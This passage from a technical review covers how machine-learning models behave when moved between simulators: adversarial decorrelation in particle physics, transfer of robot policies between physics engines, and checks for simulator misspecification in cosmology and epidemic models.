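MIEST is a less extreme example. Without the classifier penalty, features from IllustrisTNG, Astrid and SWIFT-EAGLE were already hard to tell apart. The AUC was about 0.6 for each pair of these, and about 0.8 for pairs that included SIMBA. Jo and colleagues caution that this similarity does not ensure that a network trained on one simulator will be accurate on another. The classifier works on one map at a time, but an estimate of Ω_m depends on how the maps change as Ω_m changes.

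### The warning from particle physics

Particle physicists have a further reason for caution, because they use the difference between simulators to estimate uncertainty. To estimate how much a result depends on the model of how quarks and gluons bind into particles, they commonly compare Pythia with Herwig and treat the difference as one standard deviation. An adversarial penalty can shrink this difference, and with it the estimated uncertainty, without making either simulator more accurate.

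Adversarial training can shrink the gap between simulators without reducing the error relative to real data. Suppose a hypothetical tagger's background rejection is 1,000 in Pythia, 600 in Herwig and 650 in real data. If the gap between the simulators is quoted as the uncertainty, it is 40% of the Pythia value, which is enough to cover the true error of 35%. After adversarial training, the three values are 500, 400 and 325. The quoted uncertainty has halved to 20%, but the true error is still 35%.

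Ghosh and Nachman observed this with real taggers in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021), where a third simulator, Sherpa, stood in for nature. They trained one network on Pythia to separate W jets from ordinary jets using seven measurements. They trained a second on Pythia and Herwig, with an adversary that tried to tell from the tagger's output which simulator a jet came from. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the gap in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig was about 40% for the first network and 20% for the second. The gap between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both, so the adversary had only appeared to reduce the uncertainty. The adversarial tagger also rejected less background.

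Ghosh and Nachman's other example concerns an approximation in the calculation of collision rates rather than a pair of simulators. Physicists calculate these rates as a series and stop after a few terms, which leaves the result dependent on an arbitrary quantity called the factorization scale. They halve and double this scale to estimate the effect of the missing terms. Ghosh and Nachman trained a network on lowest-order calculations to pick out collisions that produce a single top quark, then checked it against the next order. Adversarial training reduced the network's sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more, but roughly halved its background rejection. The difference between the lowest-order and next-order results stayed about the same or grew.

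Adding Sherpa to the training would not remove the objection, because a fourth variation would always be left out. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against training away such differences until physicists know all the independent sources behind them. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) makes progress on this for truncated calculations by giving each independent source of uncertainty its own parameter with a true but unknown value. This is harder to do for the binding of quarks and gluons, because physicists can compare only fitted models.

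Decorrelation can help when the network is made to ignore something measurable. In *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, Shimmin, Sadowski and Baldi (2017) used an adversary to make a tagger's output nearly independent of the jet's mass. The tagger separated signal from background slightly less well than an ordinary one, but it performed better once they included the uncertainty in the background. Physicists can measure the mass of every real jet, so they can check whether the tagger's output still depends on it. They can't do the same check for the difference between the simulators Pythia and Herwig, because that difference isn't a property of real jets.

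In a follow-up paper, *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (2022), Butter, Dillon and colleagues found a second problem. The number of particles in a jet is the best single feature for separating quark jets from gluon jets, but it is also where Pythia and Herwig differ most. A penalty that hides this difference would therefore remove the information the tagger needs most. Butter and colleagues conclude that this would make the tagger useless, though they infer this from the features and did not train such a tagger. Other features that vary less between simulators would remain, but they are much weaker.

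They trained a modern graph network on each of three simulators and tested it on all three. The table gives the AUC.

| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The network trained on Pythia has an AUC 0.096 lower on Herwig's jets than on Pythia's. Of this drop, 0.067 arises because Herwig's jets are harder to sort, and the remaining 0.029 is transfer loss. An adversary that forces equal performance on the two simulators would mostly be counteracting a real difference in difficulty.

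Butter and colleagues propose keeping the difference between the simulators and varying its size. They train a classifier to estimate w, the probability of a jet in Pythia divided by its probability in Herwig, and then train the tagger on Herwig jets with weights w^r. The training data are pure Herwig at r = 0, approximate Pythia at r = 1, and interpolate between the two at values in between. They choose r using a calibration sample with at least approximate labels, and vary it around the chosen value to see how much the result depends on it. When they used Sherpa jets as the calibration sample, r near 1 gave the best separation of quark and gluon jets but made the tagger overconfident. The tagger's probabilities matched the true share of quark jets when r was near 0.

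## Moving a control policy from one physics engine to another

A robot's control network, called a policy, works in a loop. It takes in the robot's joint angles and speeds, and sometimes a camera image, and outputs motor commands. The physics engine calculates how the robot moves, and the result becomes the policy's next input. In an unfamiliar engine, the policy's actions can therefore lead to situations that didn't occur in training. This doesn't happen with a network that estimates Ω_m, because it makes only one prediction per universe and the prediction doesn't change the universe.

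### How small differences grow

Suppose a robot's tilt grows by 10% at each time step if nothing corrects it, and the policy pushes back by 20% of the tilt. In the training engine, the tilt shrinks to 0.9 of its previous value at each step. In another engine, the foot slips, so only part of the push takes effect. The table shows the tilt over time for a robot that starts at 1 degree.

| Share of the push that takes effect | Tilt after 1 step | Tilt after 100 steps |
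|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90° | below 0.001° |
| 60% | 0.98° | 0.13° |
| 40% | 1.02° | 7.2° |

After one step, the robots in the last two rows differ by 0.04 degrees. After 100 steps, one is standing and the other is falling. A policy can tolerate a fairly large change of engine because it keeps correcting its own errors, but a slightly larger change can make it fail completely.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, give a general limit on the damage. They state it for the difference between an engine and reality, but the same argument applies to two engines:

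change in total reward ≤ [γ/(1 − γ)] · L · Δ.

Reward is the score the policy earns at each step, such as for moving forward without falling. Δ is the largest difference between the engines after a single step, over all situations and actions, and L is the most that future reward can change per unit of difference in the robot's state. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in brackets is 99. This is a worst case, and a policy that corrects itself loses far less.

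Reinforcement learning adds a further risk. The policy tries out actions, and training adjusts its weights to increase its reward. Its actions also affect which situations it encounters, so it drifts towards those that bring more reward. If an engine calculates too much grip at an unusual foot angle, a policy that finds this angle gets more reward, and training reinforces behaviour that relies on the error. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which such a search exploited a loophole in the reward rather than in the physics. A simulated humanoid, trained with a reward written by a language model, moved its legs back and forth on the spot. It received the bonus for staying upright but ended up less than 3 millimetres from where it started.

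### What differs between engines

MuJoCo's softened contacts and PhysX's repeated corrections can give different forces when a foot lands or a finger closes. The time step also affects motion, even within one engine. By default, MuJoCo divides each 0.015-second step for this humanoid into five smaller ones. When Fu and colleagues retrained the humanoid with a coarser step of 1/60 of a second, its joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They attribute this to brief spikes in the contact forces, which the smaller steps average out.

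Actuator models describe how a command becomes a force. Many policies output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a turning force, or torque:

torque = K_p · (target angle − actual angle) − K_d · joint speed.

The gains K_p and K_d set the stiffness and damping. Two simulations of the same robot can differ in these gains, the delay before a command takes effect, joint friction and maximum torque.

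Physics engines can also differ in rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed. Gears multiply this resistance, which makes the joint harder to accelerate. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym to rear up and move on its hind legs. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia to zero by default, and they report, without giving figures, that this causes failure in MuJoCo. Yet the policies they trained at zero did not fail in any of their reported MuJoCo tests, which used an inertia of 0.002 or 0.005 kg m². The problem therefore seems to come from running MuJoCo with zero inertia, even though the same value works in Isaac Gym, rather than from a policy that can't cope with heavier rotors.

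The move still made the robot's turning less accurate, which a test that only counted falls would have missed. In six test conditions, the squared error in the robot's turning rate was 1.8 to 3.2 times as high in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym, although the squared error in its horizontal velocity was slightly lower. Two of the six conditions appear to be identical, yet their turning errors in Isaac Gym were 0.17 and 0.23. Chance variation is therefore considerable, but it is smaller than the gap between these errors and MuJoCo's 0.50.

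Some differences between engines are unrelated to physics. The software that Lei and colleagues wrote to connect several engines converts all angles to radians and rescales the policy's commands to the range each engine expects. A mistake in either conversion would look like a failure of the policy to transfer.

### Taking objects from a person's hand

Christen (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers*, trained a robot arm in the Bullet physics engine to take objects from a simulated human hand. To test transfer, Christen rebuilt the same scenes in Isaac Gym and ran the trained policies there. The table gives the success rates for hands that come to rest before the robot starts and for hands that are still moving. GA-DDPG is an earlier method designed for picking up objects from a tabletop.

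| Policy | Resting hand, Bullet | Resting hand, Isaac Gym | Moving hand, Bullet | Moving hand, Isaac Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DDPG | 50% | 19% | 37% | 11% |
| GA-DDPG, trained further on handovers | 57% | 12% | 55% | 17% |
| Christen's policy | 75% | 44% | 69% | 40% |

Success rates for both versions of GA-DDPG fell below 20%. With a resting hand, further training on handovers raised success in Bullet but lowered it from 19% to 12% in Isaac Gym. This is consistent with the policy learning a shortcut that works in Bullet but not in Isaac Gym, although with 144 test scenes the drop is less than two standard errors. With a moving hand, the further training raised success in both engines.

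After the move to Isaac Gym, the robots dropped the object more often but hit the hand no more often than before. For Christen's policy, the share of resting-hand trials in which the robot dropped the object rose from 13 to 41%, while the share in which it hit the hand stayed at 9%. For the original GA-DDPG, drops rose from 19 to 47% and collisions stayed at 5%. When the robots failed to get hold of the object, they had often missed it or gripped only part of it.

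Part of the loss came from a prediction network inside Christen's system that decides when to start the grasp. Its training labels recorded whether a grasp from a given position succeeded in simulation, so they depended on how the training engine calculates contact. When Christen replaced this network with a fixed waiting time, success in Isaac Gym rose from 44% to 54% for resting hands and from 40% to 48% for moving ones. A fixed wait might also have helped in Bullet, so some of this gain may be unrelated to the change of engine. Christen also did not train a policy in Isaac Gym, so it is unclear how much of the overall drop arose because the task is harder there.

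Christen also tested the policies on a real arm. With each of two people, Christen's policy completed 41 of 60 prescribed handovers, while GA-DDPG completed 21 with one person and 33 with the other. When six other users handed over objects however they liked, Christen's policy succeeded 89% of the time and GA-DDPG 80%. Users often adjusted the object at the last moment to help the robot, which the simulated hands never did.

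### Grasping a mug by its handle

A more recent grasping policy lost much less. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (Qiu, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) trained an arm in Isaac Sim, a successor to Isaac Gym that also uses PhysX. The method rotates each depth image so the mug's handle always points the same way, and expresses the policy's commands in the same rotated frame. The policy can then reuse one movement for every position of the mug.

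In PhysX, the policy succeeded with 93% of upright mugs and 94% of inverted ones. Without retraining, it succeeded in Newton, another physics engine, with 85 to 90% of upright mugs and 85 to 88% of inverted ones. The Newton ranges cover tests with three sizes of random error in the arm's starting height, and success didn't fall steadily as this error grew.

The Newton test covered only part of the task. Qiu and colleagues used simplified collision shapes for the finger pads and the handle. Once both fingers touched the handle, a standardized procedure steadied the grip and lifted the mug. The test therefore mainly measured whether the policy reached the handle and closed the gripper at the right time. It was a much weaker test of whether an unaided grip would hold. Christen's policies lost most of their success when they had to grasp and hold the object, so a test that standardizes this phase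 may leave out the hardest part.

It is also unclear how much the rotated frame contributed to the transfer, because Qiu and colleagues report no Newton test without it. The frame clearly helps the policy learn the task, since without it success in PhysX fell to 32% for upright mugs and 41% for inverted ones. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts for each orientation, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 49% and 94%.

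### Transferring a policy and repeating a method

In the handover and mug tests, researchers trained a policy in one engine and ran it unchanged in a second. Researchers can also repeat the whole training in the second engine and check whether the method still beats its rivals. This tests each policy in the engine it was trained in, so a method might produce good policies in every engine even if none of them works in another.

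Fu and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a result repeats across training runs more than whether a policy transfers between physics engines. To make humanoids walk less jerkily, they added a module that checks progress during training and adjusts the penalties, for instance by penalizing effort at the knees more heavily. In one long MuJoCo run, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with the baseline method. When they trained both methods from scratch with three random seeds, still in MuJoCo, the reduction was only 7.2% and not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

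They then tested Isaac Lab, a training framework built on Isaac Sim. One test, which they call a direct transfer, showed a reduction of 2.2%. Two others multiplied the weight of the smoothness term by 50 and by 60, which can only have an effect if the policy is retrained, and showed reductions of 1.0% and 1.1%. None of the three reductions was significant. The term needed reweighting because it had contributed only 0.0016 to the reward per step in Isaac, compared with 0.094 afterwards. The same reward formula can thus affect the policy much more strongly in one engine than in another.

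Fu and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain in Isaac mainly to differences in how the two simulators handle time steps. But the gain over this baseline was already not significant in repeated runs on MuJoCo, so there may have been little gain to lose. Against three other methods, they found significant reductions of 26 to 32% in MuJoCo over three seeds, although their robot also fell sooner.

They also tried the method on a model of the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, so this test changed both the engine and the robot. The reward included a bonus for keeping the torso above 1.1 metres, copied from the first robot. The G1's torso is 0.79 metres high when it stands, so it could never earn the bonus. After they corrected the threshold and searched 38 settings, the average reduction was 1.7%, again not significant.

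### Randomizing physical parameters

To prepare a policy for a change of engine, researchers usually vary the physics during training. At the start of each attempt, the program draws quantities such as friction and mass at random from chosen ranges, and the policy has to cope with the full range of values. This method has the same limit as varying the parameters within one CAMELS suite. Lei and colleagues point out that the randomized versions still share one engine's contact solver, time-stepping method and actuator model.

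In tests by D'Elia and colleagues, switching physics engines increased the turning error more than lowering friction below its training range did. They varied friction between 1 and 3 in training, along with the robot's mass and random pushes. Lowering the friction to 0.4, well outside the training range, raised the squared turning error in Isaac Gym from 0.17 to 0.28. Moving to MuJoCo with friction at 1, a value inside the range, raised it to 0.50.

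*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that randomizing over too wide a range makes policies overly cautious, because one behaviour has to suit every version of the robot. It describes a shift towards measuring the real robot more carefully instead. Qiu and colleagues measured an expected source of error, the vision system's estimates of the mug's position and orientation, on 100 real scenes. They added matching noise to those estimates in training and left mass and friction fixed. Without this noise in training, success with upright mugs in simulation fell from 93% to 36%.

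### Training in several engines at once

Lei and colleagues built PolySim to train one policy on simulated robots running in several physics engines in parallel. It matches friction, masses, controller gains and time steps as closely as each engine allows, but keeps the differences caused by the contact solvers and time-stepping methods. A fair test between simulators also matches these settings as closely as possible, so that the remaining differences come from the engines themselves.

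Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid control policy to copy 14 recorded human movements in three physics engines: Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. They tested it in MuJoCo, without randomizing physical parameters. An attempt failed if the body's average position error exceeded half a metre at any point. They report that training in all three engines improved the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8% over training in Isaac Sim alone. They also ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 without further training.

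This experiment is the most direct evidence that mixing engines helps. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' co-training experiments, it changes the contact physics. But two of the three training engines, Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, use PhysX, so much of the added variety probably comes from Genesis. Isolating the benefit of mixing requires a comparison with the single engine that transfers best to MuJoCo, which may not be Isaac Sim.

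Lei and colleagues also prove that a mix of engines comes closer to reality than any single one, provided that some weighted mix has a smaller worst-case distance from reality than the best engine. Distance here is the optimal-transport cost of turning one set of possible next states into the other. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it can fail even when the engines' errors cancel on average. Suppose that a real foot slides 10 millimetres, while one engine predicts 6 and the other 14. The average prediction is right, but a mix of the two engines produces slides of 6 and 14 millimetres, each wrong by 4, so the mix is no closer to reality than either engine alone.

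The assumption can hold if the engines fail in different situations. Suppose one engine is wrong by 6 millimetres when a foot lands and 2 when it slides, and the other is wrong by 2 and 6. An equal mix has a distance of 4 in both cases, which is lower than either engine's worst case of 6. A simpler reason to expect a benefit, which the proof doesn't need, is that a policy able to cope with slides of both 6 and 14 millimetres will probably cope with 10.

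### When realism gets in the way of learning

Morgenstein and colleagues, who work on the Apollo humanoid at Apptronik and the University of Texas, argue that making a simulation realistic can prevent a policy from learning at all. Their main example is large robots. Early in training, a policy explores by sending random target angles to the joints. The stiffness gain K_p needed to hold a robot up against gravity grows in proportion to its mass times its length. If every dimension doubles, the mass grows eightfold and the required stiffness sixteenfold, but the motors' maximum torque grows only eightfold. The same random change in a target angle then uses twice as much of the available torque. With realistic gains, a big robot keeps hitting its torque limits and learns slowly. With lower gains, it learns more easily, but the policy transfers poorly to the real machine.

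They also describe "simulator lock-in". Engineers spend months matching one engine to their robot, and the measurements may not carry over to another engine. Trying a new one then takes too much work, even if that engine would be better for training.

Their solution splits the work between two engines. They first train a policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified Apollo, with low gains and without joint friction, delays or torque limits. Another network learns to predict the robot's next pose from its current state. They then train a new policy in MuJoCo, on a detailed model checked against the hardware, and reward it for following the predicted poses. Only this second policy runs on the real robot. It therefore learns in MuJoCo how to produce the movements under realistic forces, rather than only being tested there. The approach resembles choosing inputs that don't depend on the simulator, because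 a pose, unlike a motor command, means the same thing in both engines.

Morgenstein and colleagues report that the policy ran on Apollo without further training, but their paper is mainly an argument with one case study. It gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained in MuJoCo from the start. The scaling argument explains why realism could slow learning, but the size of the slowdown still has to be measured experimentally.

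### A checklist for a transfer test

1. Decide whether the question is about a trained policy or a training method. For a policy, freeze its weights and the scaling of its inputs. For a method, retrain in both engines with the same budget.

2. Write down every physical setting instead of accepting defaults: masses, friction, rotor inertia, controller gains, delays, torque limits, time step and number of smaller steps. Check thresholds in the reward too if the robot changes.

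3. Compare the engines before running the policy. Hold the robot off the ground and send the same commands in both. If the limbs already move differently, the cause lies in the actuators, time step or conversion of units, not in the contacts. Then let a foot land or a finger close.

4. Use the same task and definition of success in both engines. If one phase needs a standardized procedure, use the procedure in both and report which part of the task the policy still controls.

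5. Record how each attempt fails, and measure the quality of control as well as the success rate. Dropped objects, collisions and poor turning suggest different causes.

6. Change one setting at a time. Running the first engine with the second one's time step, for example, shows how much of the loss the time step explains.

7. Train a policy in the second engine and test it there, to separate transfer loss from a harder task.

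8. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the variation between them separately from the variation between attempts. Many attempts with one policy can't show whether the next training run would do as well.

9. If several engines supply the training data, keep another out of both training and tuning. Two programs that share a contact solver should not count as independent.

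## Detecting a mismatch when the true answer is unknown

RMSE, bias and chi-squared all compare an estimate with the true value, so nobody can calculate them for real observations, where the true value is unknown. The overconfident posteriors in the CROCODILE test were detectable only because the true Ω_m of every simulation was known. On real data, an estimate of Ω_m = 0.30 ± 0.01 looks the same whether it is accurate or off by ten times the error bar.

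Statisticians call a simulator misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that made the observed data. Almost every simulator is misspecified in this sense, because all simulators are approximations. In practice, users need to know whether the mismatch shifts the answer and whether they can detect it from the data.

### Why networks that estimate posteriors are exposed

A conventional fit calculates the likelihood, p(x | θ), for the actual data at each parameter value. Such a fit has a definite target even when the model is wrong. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explain that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on

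θ* = the value of θ that maximises E[ln p(x | θ)],

where E is an average over the real process. At θ*, the model is as close to reality as it can get, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln p_real(x) − ln p(x | θ).

Suppose a model describes measurements as a bell curve of fixed width around θ, but the real measurements are lopsided, with a mean of 3. The fit gives θ = 3, which is a sensible answer even though the model is wrong. But the closest model isn't always useful. If one measurement in 20 is instead a faulty reading of 100, the fit moves to 7.85.

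Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older simulation-based method, also selects the closest match. It draws parameter values, simulates data from each, and keeps the values whose simulations are closest to the observation. The user chooses the summaries and the distance measure that define closeness.

A trained posterior network never compares the observation with a simulation, and it has to extrapolate on unfamiliar data. Kelly and colleagues found no theory that predicts what such a network converges to under misspecification.

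Networks don't always fail in this situation. Kelly and colleagues give an example in which the assumed model builds each value of a time series from a random shock plus θ times the previous shock. Such a series has variance 1 + θ², which is at least 1. The "real" series came from a different process, with an expected variance of about 0.0007 and no correlation between neighbouring values. The sensible answer is θ = 0, the only value at which the model also produces no correlation. ABC gave this answer, and a posterior network also did well, but a network trained to estimate the likelihood put θ at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues say it is hard to predict how either kind of network will behave.

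### Four checks that need no labels

The check that needs the least computation measures how far the observation lies from the simulated data. It requires only the training simulations and a set of summaries, such as the power spectrum, calculated in the same way for the simulations and the observation. If the simulated summaries roughly follow a bell curve, the Mahalanobis distance is suitable because it counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations. Suppose two summaries have a correlation of 0.95 in the simulations, and the observation is 1.5 standard deviations above average in one and 1.5 below in the other. As in the worked example with two inputs, neither value is unusual alone, but the combination reveals the mismatch. The squared distance is 90, compared with an average of 2 for simulated data.

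This check misses any difference that the summaries leave out. It can also flag a difference that doesn't matter, as Bayer and colleagues found with three of their gravity codes.

Researchers can also run a posterior predictive check, in which they draw parameter values from the network's posterior, simulate data with each, and compare the results with the observation. This requires new simulations, which take a lot of computing time when they model gas and stars. If the simulated data don't resemble the observation, either the simulator is wrong or the network has estimated the parameters badly, and the check doesn't show which. It may also miss a real mismatch, because a wrong parameter value can compensate for an error in the simulated physics.

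Disagreement among networks is another warning sign. Several networks with similar validation losses (errors on simulated examples kept out of training) should give similar posteriors for familiar data. On unfamiliar data, their answers may differ because they depend on arbitrary details of design and training. This check needs no new simulations, and a search for the best network design usually produces enough networks to compare. It misses errors that all the networks share. For example, the ten networks that Gambhir and colleagues trained on Pythia gave nearly the same wrong quark fraction for Herwig jets.

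The remaining check estimates how probable the observation is under the simulator as a whole, averaged over the prior:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Statisticians call this quantity the evidence. A very low value means the simulator hardly ever produces data like the observation, whatever its parameters. Estimating the evidence requires another network, which may itself be inaccurate, and becomes harder as the number of summaries grows.

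### Two warning signs in a galaxy survey

Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, diagnosed a mismatch in an analysis of real galaxies from the BOSS survey. The analysis used SimBIG, a chain of programs that starts from gravity-only simulations, finds the halos, places galaxies in them by a rule with nine adjustable parameters, and imitates the survey's shape and blind spots. The researchers made 20,000 artificial catalogues, typically with over 100,000 galaxies each, and reduced each catalogue to 3,677 wavelet scattering coefficients, which describe how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale and how the clustering at one scale relates to that at another. Networks trained on these coefficients estimated five cosmological parameters, including Ω_m and σ_8.

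The first warning came from tests on two other simulation chains, where the estimates of σ_8 were biased. One chain used a different program to find halos and a simpler rule for placing galaxies. The other used different gravity simulations and a third halo finder.

The other warning came from the BOSS data themselves. Networks with similar validation losses gave very different posteriors for the same observation. Pierre and colleagues measure this disagreement with the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of N networks:

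D_v = [1/(N(N − 1))] · Σ_{i≠j} KL(q_i ‖ q_j),

where q_i is the posterior from network i. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is half the squared gap between their centres, in standard deviations. A gap of one standard deviation therefore gives 0.5 and a gap of four gives 8. Since even good networks differ a little, they divide D_v by its average for simulated catalogues. They treat a value significantly above the reference as a sign of mismatch.

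Pierre and colleagues supported the diagnosis with a simple plot of the three combinations of coefficients that vary least among the simulations. The BOSS observation lay clearly outside the cloud of simulated points. Such a plot reveals a mismatch but doesn't show how much it affects the estimates.

Their remedy has two steps. They first compared 500 catalogues from SimBIG with 500 from the chain with the simpler galaxy rule, all with the same cosmological parameters. The average values of the coefficients differed by as much as 12 standard deviations between the two sets. They discarded every coefficient whose average differed by more than one standard deviation, which removed just under half of them, mostly those for small scales. This step accounted for most of the improvement in σ_8, but the networks still disagreed about BOSS.

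In the second step, Pierre and colleagues trained a further network to transform the remaining coefficients, with an MMD penalty on the difference between the simulated catalogues and the observation. This is domain adaptation with a single unlabelled example as the target, so it is easy to overdo. A strong penalty can move the observation to the middle of the simulated data, which puts the estimate close to the middle of the prior. An even stronger penalty makes all catalogues look alike, so the posterior is just the prior. They tried penalty weights λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose λ = 1, the smallest at which the disagreement dropped sharply.

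The corrected analysis gave Ω_m = 0.32 ± 0.02 and σ_8 = 0.80 ± 0.02, substantially different from the original estimates. These uncertainties are 1.4 and 3.1 times smaller than those from a standard power spectrum analysis.

The networks' new agreement about BOSS is weak evidence that the correction worked, because Pierre and colleagues chose λ to produce it. The chain with different gravity simulations provides better evidence. They did not use it to choose the coefficients or train the networks, and the bias in σ_8 disappeared there too. They also repeated the analysis with a prior on Ω_m that ran from 0.1 to 0.4 instead of 0.5. The estimate stayed the same, although the centre of the prior moved to 0.25. They report no such test for σ_8, the parameter that had been biased.

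The method requires a new transformation for each new observation, and choosing λ means training many networks. The transformation also hides which features of the clustering determine the result, so it is little help in improving the simulator.

### Estimating how probable the observation is

Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, turn the evidence into a formal test. They use a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map between complicated data and a simple bell curve. Because the map is reversible, the flow can calculate a probability density for any input. The test works as follows:

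1. Draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a dataset with each, and train the flow on the datasets without their labels.
2. Generate artificial datasets with the flow, and train a classifier to distinguish them from simulated ones. If it does much better than guessing, the flow is not accurate enough.
3. Calculate the density of the observation and of many simulated datasets.
4. Find the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the observation. This is the p-value, and a value below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, flags the simulator as misspecified.

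Chatha and colleagues tried it on small simulated epidemics, recording the share of 100 people who had been infected by each of ten time points. They generated 1,000 epidemics with the SIR model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover with lasting immunity. They tested that model and four wrong ones. The table also gives each model's squared error in a posterior predictive check.

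| Model tested on SIR epidemics | Flagged at the 0.05 level | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| SIR (correct) | 3.6% | 0.163 |
| Risk of infection doesn't depend on the number infected | 42.0% | 0.085 |
| Nobody recovers | 41.9% | 0.128 |
| Immunity can lapse | 3.7% | 0.120 |
| Infection starts with an incubation period | 35.1% | 0.912 |

Chatha and colleagues' test missed each wrong model in more than half of the trials, although they write that their estimates reliably flag misspecified models. It flagged the model with lapsing immunity no more often than the correct one. They suspect that many of the epidemics were ambiguous, for instance because no outbreak occurred. The training method may also contribute, since it tends to make a flow overestimate the density of rare data, which makes an unusual observation look less unusual.

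The predictive check did worse. Three of the four wrong models had a lower error than the correct one, and the model with the lowest error had the wrong mechanism of infection. This score favours models whose predictions vary little, so a small error doesn't show that a model is right.

The method had similar trouble with a real epidemic. In 1971, influenza reached the island of Tristan da Cunha and infected 273 of its 284 inhabitants, 92 of them twice. Chatha and colleagues tested seven models, including one in which nobody can catch the disease twice. That model's p-value was 0.0425, which rose to 0.149 after a correction for running seven tests, so the test didn't reject a model that the medical records contradict. The flow received only the number of cases over time, averaged over three-day windows to reduce 59 numbers to 20. It didn't receive the records of who fell ill twice.

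Comparing models with each other was more informative. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two models' evidence, counted strongly against the model without reinfection. But it only ranks the candidate models, so the best of them may still be wrong.

### Methods that tolerate a mismatch

Using summaries that are insensitive to a mismatch is a simple way to reduce its effect. For example, a few faulty readings can change the mean a lot but hardly change the median. Keeping only some of the coefficients, as Pierre and colleagues did, also reduces the effect, but it loses the information in the rest.

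Robust neural posterior estimation keeps all the summaries but allows some of them to be wrong. It treats the observed summaries as a simulated set s plus an explicit error δ. Each component of δ is probably tiny but has a small chance of being large. The method trains one network to estimate the posterior from s and another to estimate how probable each s is under the simulator. It then samples values of s that are plausible under the simulator and need few large errors to match the observation, and averages their posteriors. If a summary repeatedly needs a large error, the simulator probably can't reproduce it, so the modeller can look there for the mismatch.

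*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) combines error terms with training concentrated near the observation. A broad prior can produce extreme simulations that dominate training and leave the network inaccurate near the observation. The paper finds the relevant simulations either with a short run of ABC or by training decision trees to predict the parameters and giving more weight to simulations that end up in the same branches as the observation. Choosing simulations by their summaries alone doesn't bias the posterior, because it doesn't change the distribution of parameters among simulations with the same summaries.

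In the first test, the model assumes 200 values from a Weibull distribution, which produces only positive numbers. The task is to estimate the distribution's shape. In the "observed" data, about 5% of the values came from a bell curve around −1. The three summaries were the mean, the variance and the minimum, and the model can't produce a negative minimum. The correct shape, based on the mean and variance, is about 0.789. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, each with 20,000 simulations. Where there are two figures, the first is for decision trees and the second for ABC.

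| Method | RMSE | 95% intervals that contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior network | 1.01 | 0% |
| Error terms only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Concentrated training only | 0.40, 0.46 | 19%, 17% |
| Both | 0.07, 0.09 | 85%, 98% |

Neither remedy was enough alone. Error terms without concentrated training did worse on average than no remedy, but the results varied widely between repetitions, and a few very bad repetitions probably dominate the average. Concentrated training helped, but it can't provide simulations with a negative minimum if the simulator never produces them.

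The other artificial test used six linked time series with a drift that the model left out. The combined method estimated the true noise level of 0.1 almost perfectly. The ordinary network's intervals also contained the true value in every repetition, but its estimates were no more informative than the uniform prior from 0 to 1, which would give the same bias (0.40) and RMSE (0.49).

Kelly and colleagues fitted a model of tumour growth to measurements from four mice. The true parameters were unknown, so they could compare only how well each method's simulations matched the data. The combined method with decision trees matched best for three mice and tied for best on the fourth. The combined method with ABC did worse than the ordinary network for two of the four.

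The artificial tests suit error terms because one summary was impossible or very unlikely under the model, while the others were still reliable. If a mismatch moves the summaries to values that the model can easily produce, the method has no basis for inferring an error.

### What no check on the inputs can detect

Suppose simulator A produces x = t + noise, while B produces x = t + 0.1 + noise, with the same noise distribution. Data from B at t = 0.2 then look exactly like data from A at t = 0.3.

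Any check that uses only the observation x and A's simulations is equally likely to raise an alarm for either simulator, because x has the same distribution whether it comes from B or from A at t = 0.3. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate on A's data at t = 0.3 will therefore flag B's data 5% of the time. Taking more data doesn't change this and only makes the wrong answer more precise.

The same argument applies whenever

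p_B(x | θ) = p_A(x | g(θ)),

where g(θ) is a different parameter value within A's allowed range. Networks trained on A will agree with one another, because the data are familiar. Simulations from the inferred parameters will match the observation, and its evidence will be normal. By the formal definition, A isn't even misspecified, since one of its settings reproduces the data perfectly. It just isn't the right setting.

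The epidemic with lapsing immunity comes close to this case. If immunity rarely lapses, the first ten steps look the same as with lasting immunity, and the test flagged the two models equally often.

Adding a measurement may distinguish two simulators that otherwise look alike. For example, in the single-galaxy formula of Liao and colleagues, the same q gives a different Ω_m with each suite's numbers. We can't tell from q which is right. Measuring another property of the galaxy might help, but only if the simulators predict different values for it.

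### Correcting with a few known answers

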